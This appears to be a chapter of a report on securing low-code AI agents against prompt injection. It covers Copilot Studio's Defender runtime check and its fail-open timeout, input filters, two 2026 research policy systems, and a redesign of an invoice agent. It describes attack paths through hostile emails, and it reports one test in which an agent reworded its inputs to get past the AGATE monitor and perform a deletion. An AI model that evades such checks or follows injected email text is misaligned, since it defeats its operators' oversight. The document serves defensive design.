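In Microsoft Defender's runtime check, Copilot Studio sends Defender a description of the planned call when the orchestrator is about to use a tool. According to Microsoft, this description includes recent messages, the outputs of earlier tools, the identities of the agent and user, the trigger, and the tool and its intended input values. It also includes the model's explanation of why it chose the tool. Defender replies with "allow" or "block".

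A company can instead connect another vendor's checking service or write its own. In an example from Microsoft's guide for developers, an agent plans a call that would email a customer and blind-copy an outside address. The service blocks the email and gives that address as the reason. It can't delete the address and let the rest through, because Copilot Studio accepts only a decision on the whole call. Pangea, a vendor of such a service, confirms this.

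A programmer at Contoso could write their own service to block every email from the invoice agent to anyone except the original sender. This rule would work without detecting hostile text, so clever wording wouldn't get round it. But it wouldn't stop an attacker who wants the reply in their own mailbox, because the attacker would be the original sender.

When Defender blocks a call, the agent stops. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* warns that if no one has set up the connection to Microsoft 365, Defender still blocks calls but its alerts don't appear in the portal, so security staff don't see them. Because the invoice agent has no user to notify, an attack could then fail without anyone at Contoso knowing, unless an administrator opened the agent's activity history.

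When Microsoft announced the check in September 2025, the agent treated an action as approved if the service did not answer within one second. Miller (2025), in *Defender for Cloud Apps Helps Protect Copilot Studio Agents*, reported the same limit in November. In Microsoft's set-up instructions from early 2026, the default is still to allow the action if the answer is late or there is an error, but administrators can choose to block it.

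The documentation isn't entirely consistent. The same instructions also contain a note that the tool runs after one second, without mentioning the setting, and the developer guide repeated this in June 2026. Pangea's documentation supports the reading that Copilot Studio applies whichever behaviour the administrator has chosen. An administrator can check this by connecting a test service that never responds.

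Blocking is better for the invoice agent because suppliers can wait for a confirmation. But the administrator makes this choice for a whole environment, so an outage of the checking service could stop every agent there that uses it.

Microsoft doesn't appear to have published how many attacks the check catches or how often it blocks legitimate work. One example Microsoft gives of what triggers a block is a known prompt-injection pattern. An invoice with a false account number contains no such pattern, and the resulting call looks like the work the builder intended, so Defender would probably not stop it. Copilot Studio also skips the check for agents that use classic orchestration.

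In November 2025, Miller reported that a company also needed a Defender licence for every user who benefits from the protection. The later Agent 365 licence rule covers real-time protection too, but in its notice Microsoft describes the existing protection for Copilot Studio as unchanged for companies that continue to use it. Microsoft also says there that blocking rules set up in Agent 365 itself would stop working on 1 July 2026 until someone redefined them. A company that relies on the check should send a harmless test attack after every such change to see whether Defender still blocks it.

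### Filters and firmer instructions

Input filters and firmer instructions are the easiest repairs to make but the weakest, because they leave open the path from an attacker's text to the agent's actions. A filter does make an attack harder, since the text has to get past the filter as well as mislead the agent's model, but it can still fail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a furniture shop whose chatbot has a filter for off-topic messages. The filter accepts or rejects each message as a whole, so an attacker can put an unrelated request in the same message as a question about a sofa. A hostile email that contains a plausible invoice could pass an invoice filter in the same way. A stricter filter would stop more of these emails, but it would also reject more legitimate ones.

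Measured results are also discouraging, both for defences under adaptive attack and for written rules. In their paper on approval, Wang and colleagues compare relying on written policies to asking the agent to promise to behave. Software can enforce formal rules more firmly, but few office workers can write them. A model can help write them, but in one system Wang and colleagues cite, the model's rules covered only about 71 per cent of what was necessary.

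Clear instructions are still worth writing because they help the model handle legitimate emails, for example by telling it to leave a missing due date blank, and they may stop a crude attack. But a team that has only added a sentence to the instructions should assume the harmful behaviour is still possible.

### Judging a sequence of actions

A check that looks at one call at a time can approve every step of a harmful sequence. Two research proposals from 2026 address this by keeping track of what came before.

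Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, give every tool a policy. It records, among other things, the most sensitive data the tool handles (public, internal, confidential or restricted) and whether it can send data out. Before a session starts, their software combines the policies of all the tools in it. The sensitivity of the session is

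*C* = max(*C*₀, *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ)

Here *C*₀ is the level of the starting data and *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are the levels of the tools. If *C* is confidential or higher and any tool can send data out, the software rejects the combination. Adding a tool never loosens the limits.

The software has to check the whole set of tools together, because checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, a second in B and C, and a third in A and C. Any two share a zone, but there is no zone where all three may run.

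Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft applied the method to 32 tools governed by 16 policies. The strict mode requires all tools in a session to have the same sensitivity level. The looser mode allows mixed levels but still keeps non-public data away from tools that send data out.

| Combination | Blocked in the strict mode | Blocked in the looser mode |
|---|---|---|
| Two policies | 95 of 120 (79.2%) | 51 of 120 (42.5%) |
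| Three policies | 535 of 560 (95.5%) | 339 of 560 (60.5%) |

These figures show how much the method can forbid. They depend on how the researchers labelled the tools, and they are not detection rates, because nobody attacked the system. In both modes, the email policy was incompatible with every other policy, so an agent could not look something up and email the answer. Schneider and colleagues accept such restrictions because a company can notice and correct an unnecessary block, but can't take back leaked data. That argument is good for payroll data but weak for opening hours. The researchers didn't measure how much useful work agents could have done with the blocked combinations.

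While the agent runs, the software raises the session's level whenever the agent opens something more sensitive. In one of three worked examples, an agent reads salary data and then tries to upload a file to an outside service. The software blocks the upload and ends the session.

The labels describe how secret the data is, not how trustworthy it is. In the looser mode, an agent that reads a stranger's email and then changes a supplier's bank account details would probably pass, because nothing confidential leaves the company.

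*AGATE*, a program by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), tracks who authorised an action and where its data came from. It accepts approvals only from the operator's settings or the agent software's own approval prompt, so a claim in an email that "the manager has agreed" has no effect. An approval from the prompt applies only to the exact values in the request, and by default it expires after 30 minutes or three uses. AGATE also stores short fragments of what the agent reads and looks for them in later calls. Fixed rules make the decisions, so there is no second language model for an attacker to mislead.

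In one test scenario, an agent got around AGATE. The agent was supposed to delete mail permanently only if it had standing permission, and a file contained a forged permission. AGATE blocked a call because the call's inputs matched text the agent had read. The agent then reworded the inputs, and a call to the simulated deletion tool got through.

AGATE also blocked actions in harmless tasks. In 11 file-processing scenarios, it made eight blocks across six of them. Five blocks occurred because the task legitimately reused text from a file, and two because AGATE matched file names by mistake. Only one block applied the data rule correctly. The invoice agent would probably have the same problem, since its job is to copy text from an email into a record.

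Giving the agent fewer permissions in advance had a clearer effect. In 12 business scenarios, AGATE blocked five calls for lack of authorisation when the operator had declared 22 tools as permitted, and 11 when they had declared none. But the researchers didn't measure how many ordinary tasks the agent could still complete with no declared tools, or the delay for each live call.

Neither proposal is ready for a low-code builder to switch on, and neither team tested Copilot Studio or n8n. For now, Contoso can get more protection from a simpler design.

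### The invoice agent after the repair

The following repair is an illustration that combines several of these designs. It turns the invoice agent into a fixed workflow with one model step:

1. An email arrives, and a model without tools fills in a form. The form has fields for the supplier number, invoice number, amount and due date, a box for new bank details, and a list of eight common questions.
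2. Ordinary code checks the form. An invoice number, for example, may contain at most 20 letters, digits and hyphens, which leaves little room for instructions to another agent.
3. The workflow looks up the supplier number and retrieves only the email address on file.
4. It adds an unpaid invoice, using an account that can't edit existing records.
5. It sends a standard confirmation to the address on file, with a prepared answer if the supplier asked one of the eight questions.
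6. It passes anything else to an employee.

The builder uses the finance-policy file to write the eight answers, and the workflow has no access to the file. Colleagues with questions about the policy can use a separate agent that doesn't read incoming mail.

The original agent had six candidate paths, counting the two that need no store:

| Path in the original agent | After the repair |
|---|---|
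| Email → policy file → reply | Gone, because the workflow can't search the file |
| Email → policy file → record | Gone, for the same reason |
| Email → customer records → reply | Remains, but sends only standard text to the address on file |
| Email → customer records → record | Remains, but can only add an unpaid invoice |
| Email → reply | Gone, because a reply now requires a supplier on file |
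| Email → record | Gone, because an entry now requires a supplier on file |

Two of the six remain, and the repair adds one, in which an email reaches an employee who can change bank details.

The two automatic paths can still cause trouble. An attacker can send a false invoice in the name of Alder, one of the suppliers in the tests. The workflow will record it and send Alder a confirmation, which may alert Alder to the fraud. If Contoso pays the invoice, the money goes to Alder's existing account, not the attacker's. Someone still has to compare invoices with orders before payment, as in any accounts department.

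The most dangerous path for an attack now goes through the employee. The workflow has no permission to change bank details, so the employee makes the change under their own account after calling the supplier. If they skip the call, the attack can succeed as it did before the repair.

The workflow can still handle invoice 2071. It records 1,840 euros due on 30 November, and it sends the supplier a prepared answer because the question about payment dates is on the list. But an employee now has to handle a new supplier's first invoice, correct the amount on an earlier invoice and answer unusual questions, such as whether Contoso would pay in two instalments. A supplier who writes from a new address will get no reply there until someone updates the record.

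Whether this is a good trade depends on the kind of email Contoso receives. If nine emails in ten are ordinary invoices from known suppliers, Contoso keeps most of the benefit. If half contain unusual questions, it may be better to let employees answer and use the model only to fill in the form. Either way, the team should repeat the hostile tests before it publishes the new version.

### Who should be responsible

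The builder could have made most of these changes before publishing the agent, but someone had to know they were needed. There are good arguments for leaving that judgement to trained builders, the platform or a central review team.

Builders know the work best. The person who set up the invoice agent knows that suppliers sometimes change banks and that the policy file has a confidential paragraph. Training could teach builders to ask how a stranger might exploit these facts. But a three-hour course for 300 builders takes 900 working hours, and some of those builders will never make another agent. There seems to be little evidence that such courses lead to safer agents. In the study of code review, many developers who knew about security didn't mention it until someone asked. This suggests that a few questions when a builder publishes an agent might help more than a course months earlier.

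Safer defaults apply to everyone, including people who would ignore a course. Builders also can't decide what happens when Defender responds late, and as of spring 2026 they couldn't choose a safer account for an event trigger. The company that runs the platform is the obvious one to fix such problems. But stricter defaults can break useful agents. For example, a ban on using builders' credentials would break the original invoice agent. Defaults also can't determine whether a paragraph in a policy file is confidential.

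A central team can see combinations that no single builder sees, such as an agent that writes a stranger's text into a record that another agent trusts. It also has less reason than the builder to want quick approval. But if a company has 200 agents and each review takes two hours, the first round takes 400 hours, about ten weeks of work for one person. Agents also need further review when they change. Long queues may lead employees to use tools the company doesn't know about. Central controls also take work to set up. Microsoft rates the effort of switching on Defender's check as medium.

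Schneider and colleagues propose that, for their own system, a central team define the sensitivity levels and minimum rules, and the developers of each tool describe what it does. The developers know their tool best, but they have an incentive to choose the most permissive label, so the central team audits them. When the software rejects a combination, it names the tool and rule responsible, so people know whom to ask.

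A similar division would suit low-code agents. The platform should default to the safer settings, and the builder should state what data the agent reads and who can write to it. The central team can then reserve its reviews for agents that combine untrusted input with private data or a consequential action. An agent that emails the same price list every week could be released without a review, but the original invoice agent would need one.
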